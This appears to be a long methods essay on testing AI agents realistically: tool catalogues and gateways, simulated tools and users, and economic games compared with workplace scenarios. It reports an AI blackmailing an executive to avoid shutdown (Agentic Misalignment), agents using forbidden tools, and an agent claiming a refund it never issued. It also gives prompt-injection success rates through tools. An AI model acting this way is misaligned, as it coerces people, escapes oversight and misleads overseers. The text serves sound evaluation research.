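In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave agents 102 office tasks, such as moving a dentist appointment, and showed them either 100 invented tools or only the one they needed next. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 94% of the tasks when shown only the next tool and 48% when shown all 100. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100. A tester who supplied only the next tool would therefore see both models do well and miss the 52-point gap between them with all 100 tools. However, the comparison overstates the benefit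 of a short list, because showing the agent only the right tool gives away part of the answer.

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built tasks from real MCP servers and gave each agent the tools it needed plus eight decoys. In one experiment with five models, they raised the share of decoys that were lookalikes of the right tool from none to all, and accuracy stayed flat. In tests on GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decoys with very similar descriptions raised the rate of calls to the wrong server by 0.6 percentage points, when the researchers had predicted at least 15.

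The list in that experiment stayed short and always contained the right tools. When the same researchers tested four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M3 and a Qwen model) with a catalogue of 1,168 tools, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points. A search program compared the task with every tool's description and showed the agent the eight closest matches. For more than half of the tasks, those eight did not include everything the agent needed. With MiniMax-M3, the researchers separated the effect of missing tools from the effect of a long list. Accuracy fell by 20 points when the program picked the eight tools but by only 8 when the agent saw all 1,168, so most of the loss came from the search program and not from the long list confusing the agent.

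Searching also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the four models, from 16.7 points to 6 when the program showed only four tools. A company that chose its model by testing with a short, complete list of tools could pay for an advantage that mostly disappears in deployment.

*GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added. It compared seven gateways, which are programs that sit between an agent and its tools. Four show the agent the full list of tools, and the other three let it look for tools when it needs them. The table gives the average percentage of ordinary tasks completed, using OpenAI's standard software for running agents.

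| Model and presentation | No added tools | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, full list | 75.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1, search on demand | 47.5 | 41.1 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.4, full list | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4, search on demand | 85.1 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 85.6 |

A test that stopped at 500 tools would have missed the harm done by a longer list. Having to search for tools barely affected GPT-5.4's performance but seriously hindered GPT-5.1, even before any irrelevant tools were present. Through one gateway, GPT-5.1 completed only 23% of tasks, because it failed to follow the steps for finding tools and called some that did not exist. Each figure comes from a single run of every task, so differences of a few points may be noise.

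A very long tool list can also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on ten tasks with lists of 42, 200 and 2,000 tools. The model completed nine tasks with 42 tools, eight with 200 and none with 2,000, because the descriptions of 2,000 tools exceeded that limit. When it could search for tools and call them from short scripts, it completed nine of the ten tasks with 2,000 tools.

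At the other extreme, even five tools can be too many if they are similar enough. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick one tool from a shortlist of those that best matched a request. When the right tool was on the list, the model picked it 93.1% of the time from about two tools and 87.1% from five. Part of this gap may be because the longer lists included the right tool for more of the difficult requests. Across all requests, including those where the right tool was missing from the list, the model did slightly better with the longer list, at 73.3% against 71.7%.

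These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers changed different things. Adding lookalike tools to a short list that contained every tool the agent needed did little harm. Accuracy fell when the list grew very long, when the model was weak, or when the agent never saw a tool it needed. The two studies of tool search also used different methods. In Kamiński and colleagues' study, a program chose the tools from the wording of the task. Zheng and colleagues let agents run their own searches and try again, and made searching easier by removing any added tool that was related to the task.

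No two of these studies tested the same model, so nobody can yet separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up. An experiment could do this by giving several models, from weak to strong, the same tasks and varying one thing at a time: the number of tools, how similar they are, or whether the agent sees them all or searches for them. Until then, it is safest to assume that a result holds only for the model, catalogue and gateway tested.

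Choosing wrongly between similar tools also accounts for only a small share of agents' errors. In tests by Kamiński and colleagues, 49% of errors were failures to gather all the required information, 32% were failures to call a necessary tool, and only 1.5% involved the right tool on the wrong server. A task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts. Agents solved 39% of tasks that needed one or two tools in sequence, but 13% of those that needed five or more. A small action set tends to allow only short tasks, so it can also hide how much worse agents do on longer ones.

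### Harm that the test makes impossible

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. This is a good reason to withhold tools in deployment, but in a test it can make a vulnerable agent look safe. Rai hid malicious instructions in tool results to see whether the Qwen agent would obey them, an attack called prompt injection. When the agent had access to every tool, the attack succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs. When a separate model first narrowed the selection to about 2.4 tools, the attack never succeeded. Rai calls this result "largely structural", because the agent usually had no access to the tools the attacker wanted it to use. The experiment covered only six tasks, but this explanation doesn't depend on the exact rates.

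The rate of a harmful action is the share of runs in which the action is possible, multiplied by the share of those runs in which the agent takes it. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes customer records in 1% of the runs in which it has permission to delete them. If the tester grants that permission in one run out of ten, the overall rate is 0.1%. If the tester never grants it, the rate is zero, however careless the agent is. A test report should therefore state how many runs made the harmful action possible.

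Kamiński and colleagues counted the runs in which the agent had access to a forbidden tool, such as one that deletes data. The agent used the tool in 75 of those 8,496 runs, or 0.9%. That rate is low for a single task, but an agent that handled a thousand such tasks a day would use a forbidden tool in about nine of them. The tasks required the agent only to look something up, so it had little reason to use the forbidden tool. An agent whose work includes changing and deleting data might use forbidden tools more often.

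General-purpose tools are especially easy to oversimplify. A command line or a web browser lets an agent take thousands of actions that nobody has listed. If a tester replaces the command line with a few named functions, such as "read file" and "run tests", the agent loses every route the tester didn't think of, and those are the routes a test is supposed to reveal. OpenAI's calculator hacking, for example, could never have appeared in a test without a browser.

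The way a gateway presents tools affects harm as well as accuracy. Zheng and colleagues placed malicious instructions in tools and in the data that tools returned. With GPT-5.4, these attacks succeeded 47% of the time on average when the gateway showed the full list of tools and 31% when the agent searched for them. Almost all of the gap came from attacks hidden in the tools themselves, which an agent is less likely to come across when it searches.

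A low rate of harm can also mean that the agent isn't capable of much. With the gateway that GPT-5.1 handled worst, attacks succeeded only 11% of the time, but the model also failed more than three quarters of ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.4 on the same gateway, attacks succeeded 38% of the time. A company that tested GPT-5.1 and later upgraded to GPT-5.4 would have more than tripled the attack success rate while keeping the same tools. Testers should always report how often the agent completes ordinary tasks alongside its rate of harm.

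### Situations with only bad options

Taking away the harmless actions causes the opposite error. The best-known case is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put an agent in charge of email at a fictional company. The agent learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

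The agent could have written other emails or accepted the shutdown, but the researchers had designed the scenario so that only blackmail was likely to work. They acknowledged this, noting that real deployments usually offer more options and that they knew of no similar case in real use. They still considered the result important because the models chose harm over failure, often after recognising that this was unethical.

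Anthropic had described an earlier version of the scenario a month before in its safety documentation for Claude Opus 4, which said that the model strongly preferred ethical ways of avoiding replacement, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To elicit blackmail, the testers gave it no such option. Critics, including the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, objected that the set-up read like a story written to end in blackmail. That objection is fair if someone treats the 96% figure as a forecast, but it is much weaker against Lynch and colleagues' actual claim that the failure can happen. Whether the models believed the scenario was real is a separate question.

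Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, later reran the blackmail scenario with ten models and gave the agent a legitimate alternative, a channel for raising concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from 38.7% to 1.2%. But the pause also removed the immediate threat, so it's unclear whether the drop came from that or from having another option. A lack of options also doesn't explain all the blackmail, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 sometimes used the affair as leverage when they faced neither an imminent threat nor a conflict with their goals.

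A forced-choice result can still contribute to a forecast if the tester treats it as the rate of harm in situations that leave the agent no acceptable option. Suppose that rate is 96%, and one deployment episode in 100,000 is such a situation. These situations would then produce about one harmful act per 100,000 episodes. It is usually harder to estimate how often such situations occur, and running the blackmail scenario more times doesn't help with that.

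Scoring rules can force an agent to choose a tool in a less visible way. Babu and Iyer told the agent to pick exactly one tool at each step and counted a run as failed if it picked none. Repantis and colleagues also required a choice, although the right tool was missing from about 16% of the five-tool lists. In both studies, an agent that sensibly replied "none of these" would have lost marks.

Kamiński and colleagues measured how much such rules can inflate the failure rate. An agent can fail one of their tasks by asking a reasonable question before acting or by finding a valid route nobody recorded. People reviewed 975 scoring decisions for one model. The automatic scorer had failed the model in 461 of them, and the reviewers would have passed it in 230 of those. They would also have failed it in 26 that the scorer passed. The failure rate was 47% according to the scorer and 26% according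 to the reviewers. A tester without time for a full review can read a sample of the failures and count how many were sensible behaviour.

### What the tools return

A tool's result becomes part of the text that the agent acts on, so a test with a complete set of tools can still mislead if the results are too tidy. Real tools return outdated records, half-finished pages and error messages, or don't respond at all.

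Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 public tool servers of one common type at random and tried to start each of them once, without passwords or repairs. Only 195 (49%) ran. Of the rest, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two were no longer available. On a hand-picked list of 24 servers, 16 (67%) ran, though some of the difference could be chance because the list was so short.

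A company would notice a tool that never starts, so these figures don't mean that half of its agent's tools will fail to start. The working servers are more relevant. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 59% had none of the optional labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. On the hand-picked list, 42% had none. A tester who labels every simulated tool gives the agent warnings it may not get in real use.

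Tool collections made for benchmarks can contain more near-duplicates than real ones. Afsar found that 2.8% of the real tools had a near-duplicate description, always on the same server. The figure was 16.7% in BFCL, a widely used benchmark for tool calling, even with exact copies removed, and 0.3% in another benchmark, UltraTool. Repantis and colleagues took their 370 tools from BFCL, so some of the errors they counted may have been choices between nearly identical tools that few real catalogues would contain.

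Some agents also depend on the tools' documentation. Rai had agents write short scripts that called tools, with and without notes on what each tool returns. Without the notes, the success rate fell from 89% to 66% for a Gemma model and from 56% to 16% for a Nemotron model, but barely changed for Qwen3.8-27B. If the tester documents the simulated tools better than the company documents the real ones, some agents will do far better in the test than at work.

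Replaying recorded results is an easy way to make tools realistic, but recordings go out of date. Kamiński and colleagues repeated calls from 246 recorded tasks on the live servers. Of the 938 calls that went through, only 33% returned the same result. Almost all the others succeeded but returned something different. For developer tools, 90% of results were unchanged, compared with about 20% for sources such as scientific databases and government statistics. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers could not identify. A recording made while the servers are working leaves out both the changes and the failures. It also contains no result for calls that nobody made before, so an agent that tries a new and valid approach gets an error.

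A language model can fill those gaps by imitating the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 read each tool call and wrote the response that the tool might have returned. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. With no extra context for the simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With four additions, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge was guessing. The simulator received:

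- the original session, so that it could repeat the real result when the agent made the same call, including temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that did not need the network
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would probably have returned.

Each addition tested helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up. Reproducing the original tool failures may be particularly important, because Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. If every simulated tool works, the test leaves out some of the moments when an agent is most likely to misbehave.

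A simulator that fools a judge may still fail to predict how an agent behaves with real tools. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and a stronger judge might still find differences. As a more direct check, they ran GPT-5.4 with both real and simulated tools and found that it misbehaved at similar rates. The method also depends on records of earlier sessions. A record becomes less useful when the new agent takes a different path from the original one. A company that has never deployed an agent has no sessions to replay, but it can still give the simulator a copy of its files and read-only access to its systems.

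Imitating the real environment more closely can make forecasts more accurate. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for ChatGPT was wrong by a factor of 21, and they estimate that a perfect imitation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

### Building the action set and varying it

The tester should list every tool the agent can call, with its permissions and limits, using the deployment's live configuration rather than a design document. The list should include tools that nobody expects the agent to use and tools that often fail. For the retailer's stock agent, it might contain the ordering system, the stock database, a supplier email account, an archive that no one has opened for a year, and a forecasting service that times out on Monday mornings. The test should then present these tools as the deployment will, with the same descriptions and gateway.

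A simulated version of a dangerous tool should record the call and return a believable success response. If the tool for cancelling supplier contracts always returns an error, the tester never finds out what the agent would have done after cancelling one.

Every run should give the agent a way to stop and a way to hand the problem to a person. A simulated manager should reply to the agent after about as long as a real manager would take. If the real deployment has no such channel, the company should build one before the agent starts work, because adding it only to the test would make the agent look safer than it will be. The scorer should record stopping and asking for help as separate outcomes, because an agent that refers every order to a manager avoids harm without doing any work.

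The tester then reruns the test with a larger and a smaller set of actions. It is better to add or remove one kind of tool at a time, because adding many at once could change the result for several reasons.

| Change to the deployment's action set | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Remove every tool that the task does not need | Tasks completed: the difference is the cost of having to choose |
| Add several hundred unrelated tools | Tasks completed, as a guide to what happens when the company connects more systems |
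| Add one risky permission, such as approving the agent's own orders | Harmful calls, as a share of the runs in which they were possible |
| Remove the ways to stop and to ask for help | Harmful calls: a large rise means that safety depends on those channels working |
| Make one important tool fail or return old data | Harmful calls, invented results and requests for help |

Large tool catalogues are expensive to test when the agent sees the full list. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4, adding 1,500 tools raised the text processed at each step from about 8,300 tokens (word fragments) to 233,300. When the agent searched for tools as needed, the text rose only from about 9,100 tokens to 12,600.

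A tester needs about 1,300 runs of each version to reliably detect a drop as small as GPT-5.4's 3.9 points, but fewer than 20 to detect one as large as Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Using the same tasks in both versions reduces the number somewhat. A tester with a small budget can run every task with the set of actions available in deployment, and try variations of that set only on tasks where a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to reverse.

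## Replacing abstract games with realistic scenarios

An agent can have every tool it will use at work and still face an artificial problem. To study how agents handle conflicts of interest, testers often use abstract games from economics. These games are cheap to run and easy to score, but their results may not predict how agents behave in real work.

### What the common games measure

In a public goods game, four players each start with 10 units and choose how many to put into a shared pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 40 units to 80 and each player ends with 20. If one player keeps everything while the others contribute everything, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and pays each player 15, so the player who kept their units ends with 25 and the other three end with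 15. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 10.

If *c* is a player's own contribution and *C* is the total, that player ends with:

10 − *c* + 2*C*/4

Each unit a player contributes returns half a unit to that player and half a unit to each of the other three. A player who contributes nothing therefore ends up 5 units better off than by contributing everything, whatever the others do, although the group does best when everyone contributes. The same conflict exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players.

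Other games isolate other problems.

| Game | The choice | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate with one other player or betray them | Giving up a private gain for a larger joint one |
| Common-pool resource | How much to take from a stock that regrows | Restraint |
| Collective risk | Whether to help pay to prevent a shared loss | Doing one's part when others might do it instead |
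| Stag hunt | A small safe reward, or a larger one that requires both players | Trust that the other player will take the risk |
| Chicken | Give way or hold firm, with disaster if both hold firm | Backing down |

An agent in a public goods game could keep its units because it is uncooperative, because it misread the rules, or because the prompt told it to maximise its own score. Testers usually treat the average contribution as a measure of cooperativeness, but it doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and the reason is what would carry over to another setting.

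### From a fishing lake to hundreds of players

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early attempt to make such games more lifelike, built around a common-pool problem. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish never recover. A run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months.

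The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, and most models never succeeded. When the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o succeeded in 5 of 15 runs, though a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. The models and their scores are long out of date, but researchers still build on the design, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

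One of GovSim's results has held up better. Changing the story changed how well agents did, even though the mathematics was equivalent. They did better in the fishing version than in the versions about shepherds sharing a pasture and factories polluting a river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because the agent has only one quantity to track. They present GovSim as a benchmark and a platform for studying cooperation, a more modest aim than forecasting what agents will do in a company.

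Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instead used simpler games with many more players. Their motivating example is an online service shared by many people's AI assistants, which slows down for everyone if too many assistants use it heavily. Calling a language model for every move would have been expensive, so they had each model describe a strategy in plain language and then turn it into a program that plays the game. The model writes the program before the game starts and gets no information about the game as it is played.

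Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote 9,216 strategies, as programs, for a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. Half of the prompts were for a strategy that put the group first, and half for one that put the player first. Groups of 4 to 256 programs then played for 20 rounds, and each program's only information was how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

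The researchers also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more than they did. The table shows the group's total earnings after 2,000 rounds of copying, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |

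In the groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. This may be a warning about large numbers of agents, though in the public goods game some of the effect comes from the payoffs. The multiplier stayed at 2 however many players shared the pot, so a contributor got back 0.5 units for each unit contributed in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Before applying the result to a real system, a tester should find out whether each agent's share of the benefit from restraint shrinks as much when the group grows.

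Willis and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as precise predictions of behaviour in deployment. They point out that their players had only two moves, could not revise their strategies and could not talk to one another.

### The same dilemma as a game and as a story

Researchers can test whether behaviour in an abstract game carries over to a realistic scenario by giving a model the same dilemma in both forms. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,535 dilemmas based on a public catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The abstract version removed the story and left a table of payoffs with options called "Action A" and "Action B". The next table shows how often, in per cent, two copies of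 a model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual cooperation.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: story | Bare | Stag hunt: story | Bare | Chicken: story | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 0 | 70 | 90 | 92 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 0 | 31 | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0 | 85 | 88 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 29 | 72 | 43 | 88 | 92 |
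| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 8 | 84 | 22 | 87 | 82 |

A tester who used only the bare prisoner's dilemma would conclude that Claude 4.5 Opus never cooperates and that GPT-4o is the most cooperative of the five models. When the game was presented through stories, Opus cooperated almost every time. In the stag hunt, Llama 3.3 70B fell from second place to last when stories were added. These models' results in Chicken barely changed, so the effect of the story depends on the game.

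The story results may not predict real-world behaviour better than the abstract game results. The stories involve military escalation, election manipulation and medical malpractice, subjects on which developers have probably trained their models to be careful, so an agent that shows restraint with autonomous weapons may not show it with a purchasing budget. The agent also still chooses between two options at the end of each story, so the stories add detail to the game without making it a realistic task.

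In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) used a task closer to real work. They tested 41 models in six games, then had teams of agents running on the same models analyse data and write a scientific report with a shared budget. In one of the games, players can draw on a shared pool to improve their own work. Models that drew more in this game later produced reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality.

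The other games gave mixed results. Models that took more from a common pool wrote less accurate reports, but those reports scored higher for quality. Telling agents to reason about what the other players were thinking improved cooperation in the games, but in the science task it improved only the completeness of the reports. A company that chose this instruction because of the game results would have gained less than it expected.

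Kumar and colleagues describe their findings as associations, and these may be fragile because their statistical model used eleven characteristics of each language model, including the six game scores, to explain differences between just 41 language models. Thousands of runs of the science task don't make up for the small number of language models, because each has only one score per game.

Neither study compared its games or scenarios with how agents behave in deployment. The studies show that the two formats can give different results, but not which is closer to deployment behaviour.

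### Why behaviour changes with the format

A game states the payoffs, which can by itself affect the result. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their stories, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. An agent at work gets no payoff table and has to notice for itself that, for example, a large order will leave another region without stock. An agent that shares fairly when someone has explained the conflict could still do damage at work if it fails to notice the conflict.

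Games also allow very few moves, so the retailer's $9,999 orders could not appear in one. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned single-question dilemmas into 150 scenarios in which the agent acts step by step. When agents failed to put people's interests first, they did so at step 5.28 on average, though part of that delay is built in because the scenarios require several actions to reach an outcome. Many agents that had first made the safe choice reversed it under growing pressure, which a test that ends after one answer cannot detect.

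The classic games also appear often in the training data. Cobben and colleagues asked models to name the type of game, and GPT-5.1 was right 96.5% of the time. Textbooks give betrayal as the solution to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so a model that betrays its partner may simply be giving the textbook answer. This can happen whether or not the model suspects it is being tested, which is a separate problem.

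Finally, wording affects a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic tasks. They used some versions of a task to fit a formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, then compared its predictions for a new version with those of a formula fitted to that version. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (completely different), the average gap was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.46 for the public goods game and 0.53 for a game about trust. Results from the tasks that testers use to measure cooperation were therefore among those that carried over worst to new wording.

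The four main models in that study were small or old, and better reasoning may reduce the problem. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, came close to the best of the other models in the three tasks it received, but these did not include the public goods game or the tasks about trust and fairness. For the other models, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap only from 0.37 to 0.33, and increased it in a bargaining game.

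Other studies also find large effects of wording. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reanalyses published results and estimates that models cooperate 31 percentage points more when a prompt describes sharing between friends than when it describes business. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), cooperation hardly changed when the researchers altered the sizes of the payoffs, but it fell when the prompt stressed the players' differences instead of what they had in common. If this is typical, matching the payoffs to a company's real costs may do less to make a test realistic than matching how the prompt describes the players.

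### People in the laboratory and outside it

Economists have long asked whether games predict how people behave elsewhere, and their results are mixed. In *A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (2011), Fehr and Leibbrandt had Brazilian fishermen play a public goods game and then examined their equipment. Fishermen who contributed more in the game used nets and traps with larger openings, which let young fish and shrimp escape. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. Forests were healthier in groups where more members cooperated when others did.

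Other comparisons found little or no connection. Voors, Turley and colleagues (2012) compared farmers' play in a public goods game in Sierra Leone with their behaviour in a real development project, and found no meaningful correlation. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, had people play several games and then face requests for help or donations outside the experiment. Their choices in the games explained little of how they responded to those requests, or of their past behaviour.

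In both successes, the game closely resembled how the players earned their living. The Sierra Leone study shows that such a resemblance isn't always enough.

We have less reason to expect abstract games to predict real-world behaviour in language models than in people. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that people come to the laboratory after a lifetime of competing for resources and protecting their reputations, so even a small payment represents something larger to them. A model has nothing at stake in the points it earns. It could still behave consistently without caring about points, but in the experiments on wording, models did not behave consistently across settings.

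### What games are good for

Games have a known best outcome, which realistic tasks often lack. Games also leave no room for disputes about how much an agent contributed, like those over the scoring of Kamiński and colleagues' tasks.

Games also give the tester exact control. In a four-player game of seven rounds, where a player sees only how many opponents cooperated, a player may have to respond to any of 5,461 possible histories. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy against all of them. No one could do that with a simulated company, where an agent can write any email.

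Abstract games are also quick to run. One pass through all six of Kumar and colleagues' games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single run of the science task. About 20 passes gave reliable scores. Short runs also make it possible to study groups of hundreds of agents.

These strengths make games useful in the first stage of testing, when the tester is looking for possible failures. For example, Cobben and colleagues tried five ways of helping players to cooperate. Recommendations from a trusted mediator increased the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. But two other measures increased mutual crashes in Chicken, from 6% to 26% when players could exchange messages and to 38% when they had contracts. This happened because models often did not give way when they predicted that the other player would. A company that plans to let its agents make promises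 to one another could use a game to find this risk in an afternoon, then build a realistic simulation to see whether it applies to its own agents.

### Errors that realistic scenarios introduce

A detailed scenario can look real without matching any particular deployment. A simulated retailer might have forty named employees and a believable email archive, but if its suppliers always deliver on time, the agent has little reason to hoard stock. Every invented detail is an assumption, and the tester may not know which ones affect the result.

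Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, make a similar point about simulations of human society. They argue that researchers too often accept a convincing transcript as proof of realism, when the outcome may depend on who sees which message or who acts first. Agents can write natural emails in a simulation that delivers them in an order that would never occur at the company being simulated.

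Asking a language model whether a scenario is realistic is a weak test of realism. Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 both write their scenarios and rate them for realism and correct structure, and 84.5% passed. Two people then checked 30 of the scenarios, but only to see whether they could identify the underlying game.

A better check is to calibrate the simulation, which means adjusting it until its measurable quantities match records from the real system. Reid and colleagues warn that calibration becomes harder as a simulation grows more complex, so the tester should start with a few quantities that affect the failure in question. For the retailer, these might be how often suppliers deliver late, what share of orders needs approval and how long approval takes. The tester can set these quantities from one quarter's records and check the simulation against another quarter's.

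*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared groups of models with groups of people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The selected model reproduced the early decline and later levelling off of cooperation, but not how individual people behaved. A simulation like this could match the historical average and still wrongly predict the effect of a rule change, because its simulated individuals respond to the change differently from real people.

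### Simulated users

Many realistic tests need someone for the agent to talk to, and testers usually give that role to another language model. The choice of model affects the agent's score. In the retail experiment described earlier, from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of 115 tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

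They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. By design, its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, but the two averages were close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

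Some of the error on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 31% on a task will fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, and the task would then have counted as one of the hardest. More simulated runs per task would have made this less likely.

Simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tests only with simulated users could miss that its agent serves some customers worse than others.

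Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison of 451 people and 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher when most general-purpose models simulated the user, reaching up to 77.8%. The simulated users were too helpful, tending to give all the relevant information at once and rarely pushing back when the agent made a mistake. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never sent a short one.

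Nobody has found an easy way to make simulated users behave like real ones. Four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour made the agent look worse than it did with people, probably because the models struggled to follow the task instructions. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues gave a simulator a description of how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall and predicted the agent's success less accurately.

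Scoring is also a problem. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the automatic scorer marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. People can be wrong too, because an agent may say it has issued a refund when it hasn't. A tester should look at both kinds of disagreement before trusting either score.

The participants in both studies were playing a role, with no money or parcel of their own at stake, and real customers may be even less patient. Success rates with participants are a better guide to deployment than rates with simulated users, but they may still differ from the rates with real customers.

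Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes easy and hard cases. The repeat is feasible, since Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, and at that rate 100 conversations would take about 16 hours of participants' time. If the agents rank differently with people, the tester should not rely on the simulated ranking.

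### Writing one conflict in several forms

A tester can combine the control of a game with the detail of a simulation by writing the same conflict in several forms. The conflict should come from the deployment rather than a textbook. To find one, the tester lists what each agent's owner rewards it for and looks for anything one agent can use up that another needs. Complaints and past disputes between departments are good sources of examples.

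Suppose the retailer has four regional stock agents that share one monthly budget. Each agent's score depends on how many orders its own region fills. An agent that buys extra stock early protects its region but leaves less money for the other three. The tester could write this conflict in four forms:

| Form | What the agent receives | What counts as taking too much |
|---|---|---|
| Bare game | A payoff table and two options, A and B | Choosing the option that costs the others |
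| Labelled game | The same table, with options called "order what you need" and "order extra" | Ordering extra |
| Story | A description of the budget and the regions, with the same two options but no payoffs | Ordering extra |
| Working simulation | The real tools, sales data, targets and messages, with no list of options | Buying well beyond forecast demand while other regions run short |

Each step changes as little as possible, so a change in the result suggests its cause. If the agent shares fairly until the payoffs disappear, it may not be noticing the conflict. If it shares fairly until it gets the real tools, it may have found a move that the earlier forms did not allow. The last step changes several things at once, so the tester may need to add the tools, the messages and the targets separately.

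Each form also needs several wordings. For example, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two descriptions of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. One offers a choice between cooperating and defecting, and the other between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. The tester should also shuffle the options. When Cobben and colleagues did this in a game where both players had to pick the same option, success fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points, because models had often chosen whichever option came first.

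Using more wordings is usually better than running one wording more often. Suppose an agent shares fairly in half of its runs on average, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An estimate from 200 runs of a single wording will typically be off by about 20 points, because the extra runs only measure that one wording more precisely. Spreading the 200 runs over ten wordings reduces the typical error to about 7 points.

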